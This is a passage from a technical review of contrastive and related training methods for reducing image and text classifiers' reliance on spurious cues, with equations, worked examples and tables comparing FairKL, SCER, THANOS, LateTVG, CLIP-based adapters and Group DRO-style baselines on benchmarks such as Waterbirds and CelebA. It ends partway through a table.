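$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{\sum_{n \in N} e^{s_n/\tau}}$$

This is ε-SupInfoNCE with an infinite margin, apart from the factor $1/|P|$. The last column of the table shows that it pulls equally on near and far positives and that the pull never weakens. A waterbird on land therefore counts only as much as a waterbird on water, and a typical batch has far fewer waterbirds on land.

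The other part is meant to make the second copy of the anchor image its nearest neighbour. Deng and Yang derive the InfoNCE gradient, which pulls hardest on copies that are still far away, but their printed formula pulls hardest on copies that are already near.

They argue that this part reduces reliance on shortcuts. But two copies of an image normally have the same background, so pulling them together doesn't discourage a network from encoding the background unless the augmentation changes it. Their augmentation does change colour, which is the cue in Biased-MNIST.

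On that dataset, at ρ = 0.999, the loss reached 95.0% accuracy with cue labels and 74.0% without them. SoftCon, also without labels, reached 65.6%. On photographs of faces, with cue labels, the loss beat BiasCon by 0.5 to 7.0 points across four tasks. Neither part of the formula contains the cue, and the main text says only that training works "by leveraging these categorical bias labels", so it is unclear how the labels produce the 21-point gain.

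The 74.0% is much higher than the 33.2% for ε-SupInfoNCE, which also used no cue labels, but the loss may not explain the whole difference. Barbano and colleagues left out colour changes and used a small network, while Deng and Yang used a ResNet. Measuring how much the loss contributed would require an experiment with the same network and augmentation for both methods.

### Matching distances with FairKL

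Barbano and colleagues' main remedy is FairKL, a penalty added to the loss. It targets the distance ordering described earlier, in which examples that share the anchor's cue lie closer to the anchor than other examples of the same class.

The strictest fix would make every positive equally far from the anchor, and likewise every negative. FairKL requires only that the distances have the same distribution for same-cue and different-cue examples. It treats both distributions as normal and measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

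$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_{\text{same}}^2 + (\mu_{\text{same}}-\mu_{\text{diff}})^2}{\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2} - \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{same}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2} - 1\right]$$

Here $\mu_{\text{same}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{same}}^2$ are the mean and variance of the anchor's distances to positives that share its cue, and $\mu_{\text{diff}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2$ are the same quantities for the other positives. The penalty is zero only if the means are equal and the variances are equal. A corresponding term covers the negatives. The full loss is $\alpha$ times the contrastive loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty.

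Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on water. Two other waterbirds on water lie at squared distances of 0.9 and 1.1, and two waterbirds on land at 0.4 and 1.6. Both pairs have a mean of 1.0, but their variances are 0.01 and 0.36. The penalty is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{0.01}{0.36} - \log\frac{0.01}{0.36} - 1\right] \approx 1.31$$

A penalty on the means alone would be zero, although the distance still reveals the background. Waterbirds at a distance of about 1.0 are on water, and those much nearer or farther are on land.

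EnD, an earlier method by Barbano, Grangetto and Tartaglione, has this limitation. It lowers the similarity between examples that share a cue and raises it between examples of the same class that have different cues. Barbano and colleagues show that, with equal weights, this amounts to matching the means.

Matching the means achieves more when it holds for every anchor in the class. Let $a$ and $a'$ be random waterbirds on water and $b$ and $b'$ random waterbirds on land, all given by their representations. Then

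$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|a-b\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|a-a'\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|b-b'\|^2 = 2\,\|\bar a - \bar b\|^2$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average representations of the two groups. If the mean distances match for every anchor, the left side is zero, so the two averages coincide. The groups can still spread out in different directions around that point, and a non-linear classifier could use the difference. For vectors of length 1, the variance of the squared distances from an anchor $z$ to a group is $4z^\top \Sigma z$, where $\Sigma$ is the group's covariance matrix. Matching the variances therefore also makes the groups spread equally along the anchors' directions.

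### What FairKL adds

On Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.999, adding FairKL had a far larger effect than changing the underlying loss:

| Loss | Without FairKL | With FairKL |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8% | 79.9% |
| ε-SupCon | 24.4% | 89.5% |
| ε-SupInfoNCE | 33.2% | 90.5% |

The penalty raised accuracy by 57 to 68 points. With the penalty in place, replacing cross-entropy with ε-SupInfoNCE added about 11 points. Dropping SupCon's extra condition added only one point, less than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the penalty, which can be added to any loss, contrastive or not.

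EnD scored 59.5% on the same test, but Barbano and colleagues took that figure from Hong and Yang, so the gap may have causes other than the variances. They tested the variances more directly on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 2% cue-conflicting images, where adding them to the penalty raised its score slightly, from 39.9% with means only to 41.5%.

FairKL's success on Biased-MNIST also depends on giving the contrastive loss a very small weight. These are the accuracies at ρ = 0.999 with $\epsilon = 0$:

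| Weight of the penalty, λ | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89.6% | 31.6% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 43.2% | 31.8% |

With equal weights of 1, adding FairKL to ε-SupInfoNCE did no better than ε-SupInfoNCE alone. This may be because many batches contain no cue-conflicting image. In those batches the penalty has nothing to compare, so only the contrastive loss trains the network, and it mostly rewards colour. A small $\alpha$ keeps those batches from dominating training.

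At ρ = 0.99, a weight of $\alpha = 0.1$ worked best. Choosing the right weight therefore requires either knowing roughly how strong the correlation is or having validation images in which the cue and the class are unrelated.

Rare conflicts can also make the divergence undefined. If an anchor has only one positive with a different cue, the variance of that single distance is zero, and the formula divides by the variance. Barbano and colleagues mention a simpler penalty that avoids this division, using the squared differences between the means and between the standard deviations.

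FairKL did less well on harder images. The table compares it with an ordinary network and with DFA, the strongest earlier method in the paper's comparison. DFA separates cue features from core features inside the network and recombines them to create new training examples.

| Dataset | Cue-conflicting images | Ordinary network | DFA | ε-SupInfoNCE with FairKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
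| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.8% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.1% | 41.8% | 41.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4% | 51.1% | 50.7% |
| bFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 64.8% |

FairKL outperformed the ordinary network by 8 to 11 points, but DFA by at most 3.4. When 0.5% of the images conflicted with the cue, SelecMix scored 5 to 7 points higher than FairKL on both datasets without using cue labels, though its figures were somewhat optimistic. FairKL's gains may be smaller partly because its penalty discourages use of the cue without adding information about the objects. Digits are easy to learn once the network stops relying on colour, but the objects in CIFAR-10 are harder. A network can also match the training distances by memorising the conflicting images.

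FairKL needs the cue value of every training image, or a model that estimates it. For a nine-class version of ImageNet, Barbano and colleagues estimated texture similarity with a network that classifies images from small patches and so picks up texture more readily than overall shape. If this network gives an image a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, the image counts as 80% same-cue and 20% different-cue. FairKL's accuracy averaged over texture groups was 94.8%, 0.7 points above SoftCon's. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, FairKL scored 35.7%, SoftCon 34.1% and an ordinary network 30.5%.

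### Penalising the classifier as well

FairKL changes the representation, but a final classifier trained on correlated data can still amplify any remaining trace of the cue. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) penalises the representation and the classifier together. Its non-contrastive method, SCER, builds on Group DRO's worst-group loss and compares the average representations of whole groups instead of individual examples.

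SCER first averages the representations in each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land gives a spurious direction, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. After averaging these over classes and backgrounds, it computes

$$L_{\text{spur}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\beta_j^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top \Sigma \beta_j}}$$

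where $m$ is the number of classes, $\beta_j$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $j$, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is the spurious direction, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations. The square root is the standard deviation of the classifier's output for class $j$. The fraction therefore measures how far a change of background moves that output, in standard deviations. Shrinking the cue in the representation doesn't lower it if the classifier compensates with a larger weight.

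A corresponding $L_{\text{core}}$ uses the core direction. The full loss adds $\lambda_{\text{spur}}L_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}}L_{\text{core}}$ to the worst-group loss. The motivation is a theorem that, in the usual case where the minority groups do worst, gives the worst-group error as

$$E = \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{spur}} - \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{core}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $L_{\text{core}}$ is 3 and $L_{\text{spur}}$ is 1, the error is about 16%. Reducing $L_{\text{spur}}$ to zero lowers it to about 7%, and so does raising $L_{\text{core}}$ to 4.

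The printed definitions don't quite measure this. They discard signs by taking the absolute value of each entry in the difference between group averages. If water raises one entry by 1 and lowers another by 1, a classifier that subtracts the second entry from the first uses the background heavily, yet its $\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is zero. The two terms of the sum also cancel in a two-class network whose weight vectors are opposites. An implementation would have to treat signs differently to measure what the theorem describes.

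SCER reached worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, against 78.6% and 89.0% for Group DRO. The Waterbirds gain depends heavily on the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues report 89.9% for Group DRO. On text, SCER scored 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MultiNLI, 3.4 and 0.8 points above Group DRO.

Experiments on the red and green Colored MNIST distinguish the effect of the penalty from that of the worst-group loss. In this dataset, flipped labels limit a classifier that uses only digit shape to about 75% accuracy.

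| Training data | Group DRO, worst group | SCER, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% correlation | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| 95% correlation | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| 99% correlation | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| One group missing | 44.1% | 59.6% |

The extra terms made little difference at 80% but added 15 to 17 points when a group was very small or absent. With one group missing, the other class still appears in both colours, so the network can learn what a change of colour looks like. At 95%, using only the spurious term or only the core term gave 71.6%, so both terms contributed.

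SCER needs group labels, but a method called EIIL can infer them. On another version of Colored MNIST, the inferred groups matched the true ones for more than 95% of images. Average accuracy with these groups was 72.6% for SCER and 68.2% for Group DRO. The standard deviations were 5.5 and 7.0 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Keeping the cue to find weak groups

The spread loss keeps information that FairKL tries to erase. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Details Matter*, introduced it to prevent class collapse, and Chen and colleagues developed it further. In Chen and colleagues' notation, it is

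$$L_{\text{spread}} = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{sup}} + \alpha L_{\text{within}}, \qquad L_{\text{within}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{copy}}/\tau}}{\sum_{p \in P} e^{s_p/\tau}}$$

$L_{\text{sup}}$ is ε-SupInfoNCE with $\epsilon = 0$, averaged over the positives. $s_{\text{copy}}$ is the anchor's similarity to its altered copy. The second term pulls the anchor and its altered copy together and pushes other images of the class away.

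The weight $\alpha$ controls how far a class spreads out. Chen and colleagues study two classes, each placed on two points at equal angles from its ideal position. They prove that a spread-out arrangement of this kind can beat both complete collapse and an even spread over the sphere when $\alpha$ lies between 2/3 and a limit set by the temperature and the number of dimensions.

Since spread alone doesn't determine which images lie close together, they also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction requires the compressed version to keep details that the class label leaves out. They append this version to the contrastive representation and call the combination THANOS.

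Both papers use these representations to cluster the images within each class, then train the robust classifier with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups. The first network should therefore retain the background, because it has to separate waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. The Group DRO classifier should then learn not to rely on the background. FairKL's network directly supplies the features for the final prediction, so any remaining trace of the cue is a risk. The two approaches would conflict only if the same representation had to serve both purposes.

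The table shows how well the clusters recovered the true groups, as an F1 score out of 100, and the worst-group accuracy after Group DRO.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds, recovery | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, recovery | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.3 | 88.4% | 24.2 | 55.0% |
| SupCon | 47.2 | 86.5% | 19.4 | 66.1% |
| Spread loss | 59.0 | 89.0% | 24.8 | 67.8% |
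| THANOS | 59.0 | 88.6% | 24.8 | 89.4% |
| True group labels | – | 90.7% | – | 88.9% |

On Waterbirds, the choice of loss made little difference. Clusters from a cross-entropy network already led to 88.4%, so Group DRO was presumably responsible for most of that score. On CelebA, THANOS scored 21.6 points higher than the spread loss, but its F1 score for recovering the groups was identical, so better recovery, at least as measured by F1, can't explain the gain. THANOS even scored slightly higher than the true group labels. Chen and colleagues note that recovery and robustness don't always go together and that this needs further study.

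On ISIC skin images, THANOS and the spread loss recovered the groups better than SupCon did, but their worst-group AUROC, a measure of ranking quality, was slightly lower (92.6 against 93.3).

Fu and colleagues also use the spread loss to correct wrong labels. They treat an image that lies far from the rest of its class as mislabelled and give it the label of the nearest cluster. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, this recovered 75% of the lost performance, compared with 45% for SupCon. On Waterbirds, images of waterbirds on land may also lie far from the rest of their class, so the same rule could relabel them as landbirds.

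## Does the approach work with self-supervised and large pretrained models, and with text?

Self-supervised pretraining has no class labels, so it cannot pair a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land. Its positive pairs are two altered views of one image, usually random crops with changed colours. Two crops of a gull at sea will normally both contain water, but one may miss most of the gull. Training a network to represent these views similarly encourages it to encode the water and can discourage it from encoding the gull.

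Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, estimated how often this happens by training a classifier to tell two groups apart and testing it on altered images. A high error suggests that the alterations blur the difference between the groups.

| Dataset | Error when groups differ only in class | Error when groups differ only in cue |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% |
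| Coloured MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% |
| MetaShift (photographs in different contexts) | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% |

On all four datasets, the altered images preserved the spurious cue better than the class. Some of the errors in identifying the class would also occur on unaltered images, since birds are harder to tell apart than land and water, so the gap is not entirely due to augmentation.

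A small model shows what a contrastive loss does with such views. Take four equally large groups, so that class and cue are unrelated. Let $r$ be the weight of positive pairs whose two views look like the same group, $k$ the weight of pairs that share only the cue, $c$ of pairs that share only the class, and $o$ of pairs that share neither. Hamidieh and colleagues show that the spectral contrastive loss then gives the two features coordinates of size

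$$\text{cue: } \sqrt{r+k-c-o} \qquad \text{class: } \sqrt{r+c-k-o}$$

The cue gets the larger coordinate whenever $k$ is greater than $c$, even without any correlation in the data. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier trained on this representation will rely on the cue. But if the representation has room for both coordinates, the class coordinate still separates the classes perfectly, and a classifier trained on balanced labels can use it. If there is room for only one, minimizing the loss keeps the cue coordinate and drops the class coordinate.

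### Larger embeddings and mixed losses

Xue and colleagues' linear model also loses class features when the embedding has too few dimensions. It needs $K+1$ dimensions to keep all $K$ features. In a smaller embedding, the solution with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most between examples.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 by adding one random bit to each image as an extra channel. As they widened a ResNet-18 from 4 to 64 and then 128 units, accuracy on the 20 broad classes rose from 23.5% to 52.3% and 57.4%. The wider networks also had more capacity in every other layer, so the larger embedding may not explain the whole gain.

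Enlarging the embedding made little difference in experiments on MNIST where each image had 15 random bits that augmentation left intact. The remedy in that case is an augmentation that disrupts the irrelevant feature, such as changing the colours when colour is the problem.

The mixed loss that Xue and colleagues used against class collapse also helps against feature suppression, because its supervised part keeps class features that are hard to learn. They prove that the smallest-weight solution for the sum can retain both the class and the subclass where each loss alone would drop one of them. On CIFAR-100 with the random bit, the results were:

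| Loss | Subclass accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.1% | 61.1% |
| Self-supervised | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Both (80% supervised) | 35.7% | 63.9% |

The random bit is unrelated to the class, so these experiments test feature suppression, not reliance on a spurious cue. On Waterbirds, the self-supervised part would probably help preserve the background too, because the background helps tell one waterbird photograph from another.

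### Self-supervised training on data with a known cue

Hamidieh and colleagues pretrained networks from random weights on correlated data, then fitted a linear classifier on a subset with equally large groups. The final layer therefore had little reason to use the cue. They tested SimCLR and SimSiam, which pulls two views together without using negatives. They also tested their own change to both methods, LateTVG. It passes one of the two views through a copy of the encoder in which the smallest weights of the later layers are set to zero. The idea is that pruning damages the representations of rare examples most, so the loss gives those examples more weight. These are the worst-group accuracies:

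| Dataset | SimCLR | SimCLR with LateTVG | SimSiam | SimSiam with LateTVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 76.7% | 82.2% | 77.5% | 83.1% |
| Coloured MNIST | 81.7% | 83.8% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| MetaShift | 45.5% | 59.3% | 42.3% | 79.6% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 36.5% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 61.4% |
| Waterbirds | 43.8% | 55.4% | 48.3% | 56.3% |

LateTVG helped in every case, but two of the gains are uncertain. Another table in the paper gives a different SimSiam baseline on coloured MNIST, 75.4%, and the 5.3-point discrepancy is larger than either gain on that dataset. The 79.6% on MetaShift is also hard to reconcile with the paper's plot of LateTVG's accuracy there, because the plot's axis ends at 60%.

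On Waterbirds, the main problem seems to be that the networks learned little about the birds. Hamidieh and colleagues trained a classifier on the SimSiam representation to separate the two classes on the same background. Its error was 44.9%, not far from guessing, and 44.6% with LateTVG. The error for telling backgrounds apart within a class was only 9.4%, or 13.5% with LateTVG. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which is very few for pretraining from random weights.

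Balancing the groups during pretraining did not reliably help. Repeating images from the small groups raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 on Spurious CIFAR-10. This agrees with the four-group model, in which the cue can dominate even when all groups are the same size.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, change the sampling without knowing the groups. They noticed that during SimCLR training, the two views of a cue-conflicting image become similar more slowly than those of a cue-aligned image. Their method, LA-SSL, tracks this similarity $s$ for each image as a moving average and draws the image with probability proportional to

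$$h(s) = \max\left(0,\; s^* - \gamma(s - s^*)\right)$$

where $s^*$ is a chosen percentile of the similarities and $\gamma$ controls how steeply the probability falls. With $s^* = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 2$, an image at similarity 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, one at 0.8 gets 0.2, and one at 0.9 or above is never drawn.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated LA-SSL on Corrupted CIFAR-10, training the final classifier on the same correlated data as the encoder. The test images had random corruptions. This report's table includes the supervised method JTT. Zhu and colleagues print JTT's four scores in an order that would mean accuracy rises as the correlation strengthens, so the table reverses them.

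| Cue-aligned training images | SimCLR | LA-SSL | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 42.2% |
| 98% | 36.6% | 40.5% | 33.4% |
| 99% | 29.7% | 31.6% | 26.9% |
| 99.5% | 23.0% | 24.2% | 24.7% |

LA-SSL improved on SimCLR by one to four points, with the smallest gain where the correlation was strongest. The choice of pretraining method mattered more. DINO, which also learns from pairs of views but without explicit negatives, reached 52.8% at the 95% level before any change in sampling, while SimSiam reached only 21.2%.

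The gains were small on photographs too. On CelebA, LA-SSL raised the share of blond men that the classifier identified from 37.2% to 38.9%. The sampling rule also favours images that are slow to learn because they are blurred or otherwise unusual.

### When the positive is a caption

CLIP, a widely used image–text model, learns from images and captions collected from the web. InfoNCE trains its image and text encoders to place each image near its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch. To classify an image, users can compare it with phrases such as "a photo of a landbird" and choose the nearest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the new task.

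Pairing an image with a caption gives more control over what the pair shares than pairing it with a second crop of the same image. If a photo of a gull over water is captioned only "a gull", the water is in the image but not in the caption. But if gulls usually appear over water, the image encoder can still use water to match the image to its caption.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested what happens when an image and its caption share an easy cue. They gave each image a number, pasted it onto the image as handwritten digits, and added it to the end of the captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP and trained VSE++, a smaller model, from scratch. The table shows how often a correct caption ranked first for a test image when the test data had no numbers. The last column shows the results with an added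 loss that requires the caption's representation to retain enough information to reconstruct the caption's meaning.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% | 18.9% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% | 24.7% |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% |

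VSE++ learned almost nothing except the numbers. Fine-tuning reduced CLIP's accuracy, so it lost some of what it had learned before. Reconstruction and implicit feature modification both helped, but neither eliminated the performance gap.

The numbers did this damage only when they helped match an image to its caption. Adding them to only the images or only the captions left CLIP's results unchanged and lowered those of VSE++ only slightly, if at all. Giving every pair the same number also had no effect on CLIP, as the triplet model predicts for a constant cue. However, a unique number is a far stronger cue than a background because it identifies the pair completely.

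### Is CLIP itself robust?

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test made up of about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each animal is photographed against one common background and one less common but plausible one. When choosing among 1,000 class names, one CLIP model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

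All 21 CLIP models that they tested did worse on the less common backgrounds, by between 9 and 30 points. These six show how the drop depends on the image encoder and the training data:

| Image encoder | Training data | Common background | Less common background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
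| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Training ViT-B/16 on five times as much LAION data hardly changed the drop. Larger encoders and more carefully filtered data (DFN and DataComp) reduced it. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models on data with artificial cues and found that the CLIP loss made them no more robust than ordinary supervised training did.

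The CounterAnimal paper reports that networks trained on ImageNet labels lost less accuracy on its dataset than CLIP models did. But the dataset's animals and backgrounds were chosen using the errors of the first model in the table. It includes only animals for which that model's accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds, and it uses the model's best and worst background for each. Any model with different weaknesses will tend to look better on such a test, so the comparison with ImageNet networks is weak evidence against contrastive training.

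The background may not cause the whole drop either. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so its pose and size differ from those of a flamingo standing in water. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with OCCAM, a method that masks out the background before classification. The gap hardly changed for some models, including the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, where it stayed at about 10 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species.

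How CLIP's embeddings are used for classification also matters. *From What to How* (2025) compared matching images to text with training a linear classifier on the image embeddings. Matching to text was more robust to spurious cues but worse at handling ambiguous class names and writing in the image.

### Contrastive Adapters

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, apply the idea of choosing pairs to models that are too expensive to retrain. They compute CLIP's embedding of each training image once, then train a small two-layer network, called an adapter, to transform these embeddings. The method works as follows:

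1. Classify every training image zero-shot.
2. Take an image that CLIP got wrong as the anchor. On Waterbirds, this might be a waterbird on land.
3. Take as positives images of the same class that CLIP got right, such as waterbirds on water.
4. Take as negatives the images of other classes whose embeddings lie nearest to the anchor, which will often be landbirds on land.
5. Train the adapter on a supervised contrastive loss plus cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, draw wrongly and correctly classified images equally often.

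The contrastive loss has the form of ε-SupInfoNCE with $\epsilon = 0$. The table shows the results with CLIP's ResNet-50. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains only a linear classifier, on data balanced between the images that CLIP classified correctly and those it misclassified. Here, DFR balances the data by repeating images from the smaller groups.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst | CelebA, average |
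|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 81.9% |
| Linear classifier | 7.9% | 93.5% | 11.9% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8% | 96.0% | 36.1% | 94.2% |
| DFR | 51.3% | 92.4% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |

The linear classifier shows that training on correlated data can easily make a pretrained model worse. The frozen embeddings still contained the information about birds, since the contrastive adapter used the same embeddings and gained 47 points over zero-shot classification on Waterbirds. With a larger image encoder, ViT-L/14, the adapter's worst-group accuracy was 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA.

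On CelebA, DFR came within half a point of the contrastive adapter just by balancing the data. On Waterbirds, the contrastive adapter did far better, but the gain could come from the adapter, the contrastive loss, or both, since DFR uses neither. Comparing the contrastive adapter with an ordinary one trained on the same balanced batches would measure what the contrastive loss adds.

The adapter has about 263,000 trainable weights, roughly 1% as many as a ResNet-50. When Zhang and Ré trained it on only 100 Waterbirds images, with just one from the smallest group, its worst-group accuracy was still 20.8 points higher than zero-shot. The method uses group labels in the validation set to choose its settings, but not for training.

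Contrastive adapters worked less well when the groups did not come from a spurious cue. On Living-17, where the groups are subclasses of similar size, an ordinary adapter scored 70.7% on the worst group and the contrastive adapter scored 62.0%. Adapters also cannot recover a core feature that CLIP's embeddings omit, which can happen with medical images unlike its training data.

### Choosing the prompt instead

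Changing the text takes even less computation. *SAGE* (spuriousness-aware guided exploration, not the image-generating method of the same name) needs no training. For each image, it tries 80 phrasings, such as "a photo of a [class]", and keeps the one with the largest difference between the image's highest and lowest similarity to a class name.

Selecting the phrasing raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over five CLIP-type models, from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA. Picking a phrasing at random gave 40.1% on Waterbirds, so 3.4 of the 8.2 points gained there came from moving away from the default phrasing. With CLIP's ResNet-50, random phrasings did better than the selected ones (45.8% against 41.3%).

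The selection rule is based only on the size of the gap between the similarities, not on which class has the higher similarity. A phrasing that ties "landbird" strongly to forests could produce a large gap for a waterbird in a forest, so the rule would favour the wrong answer. On Waterbirds, even the improved scores are far below those of the contrastive adapters.

### Text and counterfactual pairs

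Class-based pairs apply directly to text, as Correct-N-Contrast's result on CivilComments shows. With text, people can also write pairs that a dataset lacks. A counterfactual pair consists of an original text and a minimal edit that flips its label. For example, someone might take a toxic comment that mentions a religious group and remove the insult but keep the mention.

If the original is the anchor and the edit is its negative, the two always share the cue. In the two-feature model, the triplet loss becomes

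$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - 4w_c^2 + 4w_s^2\delta_p\right)$$

where $\delta_p$ is 1 if the positive's cue differs from the anchor's. No triplet can now reward the cue. If a mention went with the toxic label 95% of the time, and non-toxic comments lacked one equally often, random positives would share the anchor's cue in 90.5% of triplets, which would be neutral. The other 9.5% would penalise it. With random negatives, most triplets would reward the cue. A second kind of edit, which changes the group mentioned or removes the mention but keeps the insult, supplies positives with a different cue. Every triplet that uses both edits penalises the cue.

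Editing every comment also removes the correlation from the dataset, because each mention then occurs equally often with both labels. Ordinary cross-entropy training benefits from this too, so an experiment has to compare the two losses on the same edited comments to show that a contrastive loss helps beyond the editing itself.

The edit can introduce a cue of its own. Suppose edited comments sound slightly stilted, and the encoder represents this trace with weight $w_t$. When the anchor and the positive are originals and the negative is an edit, the loss is

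$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - 4w_c^2 - 4w_t^2 + 4w_s^2\delta_p\right)$$

Detecting the trace now lowers the loss exactly as much as detecting toxicity does. The network could meet the margin by learning to recognise edited text, which would not help it tell new, unedited comments apart. This can happen even if editors make as many civil comments toxic as toxic comments civil, so that the trace does not predict the label across the dataset.

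Using an edited comment as the positive too solves this problem, because the trace then adds the same amount to both distances and cancels. For a toxic anchor, that positive would be a civil comment that someone has made toxic, so the dataset needs edits in both directions. If only half of the positives are edits, the trace's growth rate relative to its size is still half that of the core feature early in training.

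Editing in only one direction is worse than editing in both. If editors only remove insults, every edited comment is non-toxic, so the final classifier can also use traces of editing to predict the label. A linear probe trained separately within each class to predict whether a comment was edited would show whether the encoder has learned these traces.

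## How do contrastive methods compare with the alternatives?

Most alternatives to contrastive learning keep the cross-entropy loss but change how much each training example counts or retrain only the final layer. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the best of them match or slightly exceed the published worst-group accuracy of Correct-N-Contrast, Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses an estimated cue to choose pairs. But the methods use different amounts of group information, and the published figures for Correct-N-Contrast all seem to come from its original paper.

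### The main rivals

Group DRO aims to minimise the loss on the worst group. It gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and updates the network on the weighted total. It therefore needs a group label for every training example. According to Joshi and colleagues, it also needs a very small learning rate and strong regularisation to work well.

JTT ("just train twice") trains a first network for only a few epochs and treats the examples it misclassifies as probably conflicting with the spurious cue. It then trains a second network on those examples several times as often as on the rest. Training needs no group labels, but choosing the number of epochs and repeats requires a validation set that has them.

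Data balancing also uses group labels for the training set. Group balancing fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from each group. A cruder version, SUBG, discards examples until all groups are the same size, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), discussed earlier as an alternative to contrastive adapters, changes only the last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train an ordinary ERM network, freeze it, and fit a new last layer to validation images drawn equally from every group. They repeat the last step with ten random subsets and average the weights. DFR needs no group labels for the training set, but it uses validation group labels for training, while other methods use them only to choose settings.

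Their comparison gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels in training set | Group labels in validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | None | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | None | To choose settings | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| SUBG | All | To choose settings | 89.1% | 85.6% | – |
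| Group DRO | All | To choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| DFR | None | To choose settings and train the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |

DFR's average accuracy was also 1.4 to 5.5 points higher than Correct-N-Contrast's. SUBG reached 89.1% with only 224 images, which suggests that the ImageNet weights already provide most of what a network needs to recognise these birds.

### Does the representation need to change?

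If an ERM network already encodes the core features and merely gives the cue too much weight, there is no need to reshape its representation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Training images with the usual background | Tested on normal backgrounds | Tested on grey |
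|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
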